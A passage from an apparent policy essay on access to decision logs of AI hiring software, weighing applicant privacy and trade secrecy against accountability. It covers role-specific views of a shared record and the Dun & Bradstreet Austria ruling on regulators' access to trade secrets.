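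Another 28 documents partially described a way to challenge an action. The counts are weaker evidence than the examples. One person classified the documents, and the sample favoured those with technical detail. A paper on how agents edit code would not normally describe an appeals process, and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

### Privacy and secrecy

Giving everyone the full log would solve the access problem but could expose sensitive information. The log of a program that ranks job applicants may contain hundreds of applicants' CVs and show how quickly each recruiter works. It may also reveal the provider's instructions to the language model, which competitors could copy.

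Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the same record, linked by a shared identifier. For applicant 318, the views might be:

| Reader | View of record 318 |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Model version, processing steps, score and errors, with no name |
| Recruiter | CV, score, minimum score and any override |
| Supervisory authority | The whole record |
| Applicant | Her data as the software read it, the main elements of the decision, who is responsible, and how to challenge it |

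If the software misread "12 years" on a CV as "2 years", the applicant would notice at once, while an engineer without access to the CV might never notice. The applicant's view of the log wouldn't reveal other applicants' data or the provider's instructions.

Trade secrecy can justify not publishing a log, but it is a weak reason to withhold the log from a regulator. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't automatically bar access because a trade secret is involved.

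The company still produces the views, so it could leave an embarrassing field out of the applicant's view. The authority can use the shared identifier to compare her view with the full record, but she can't. Her view also can't show discrimination that appears only across many applicants. To test whether women scored lower than men with similar CVs, an equality body would need the records of all the applicants and their sex, which the employer may have left out of the log to protect their privacy.
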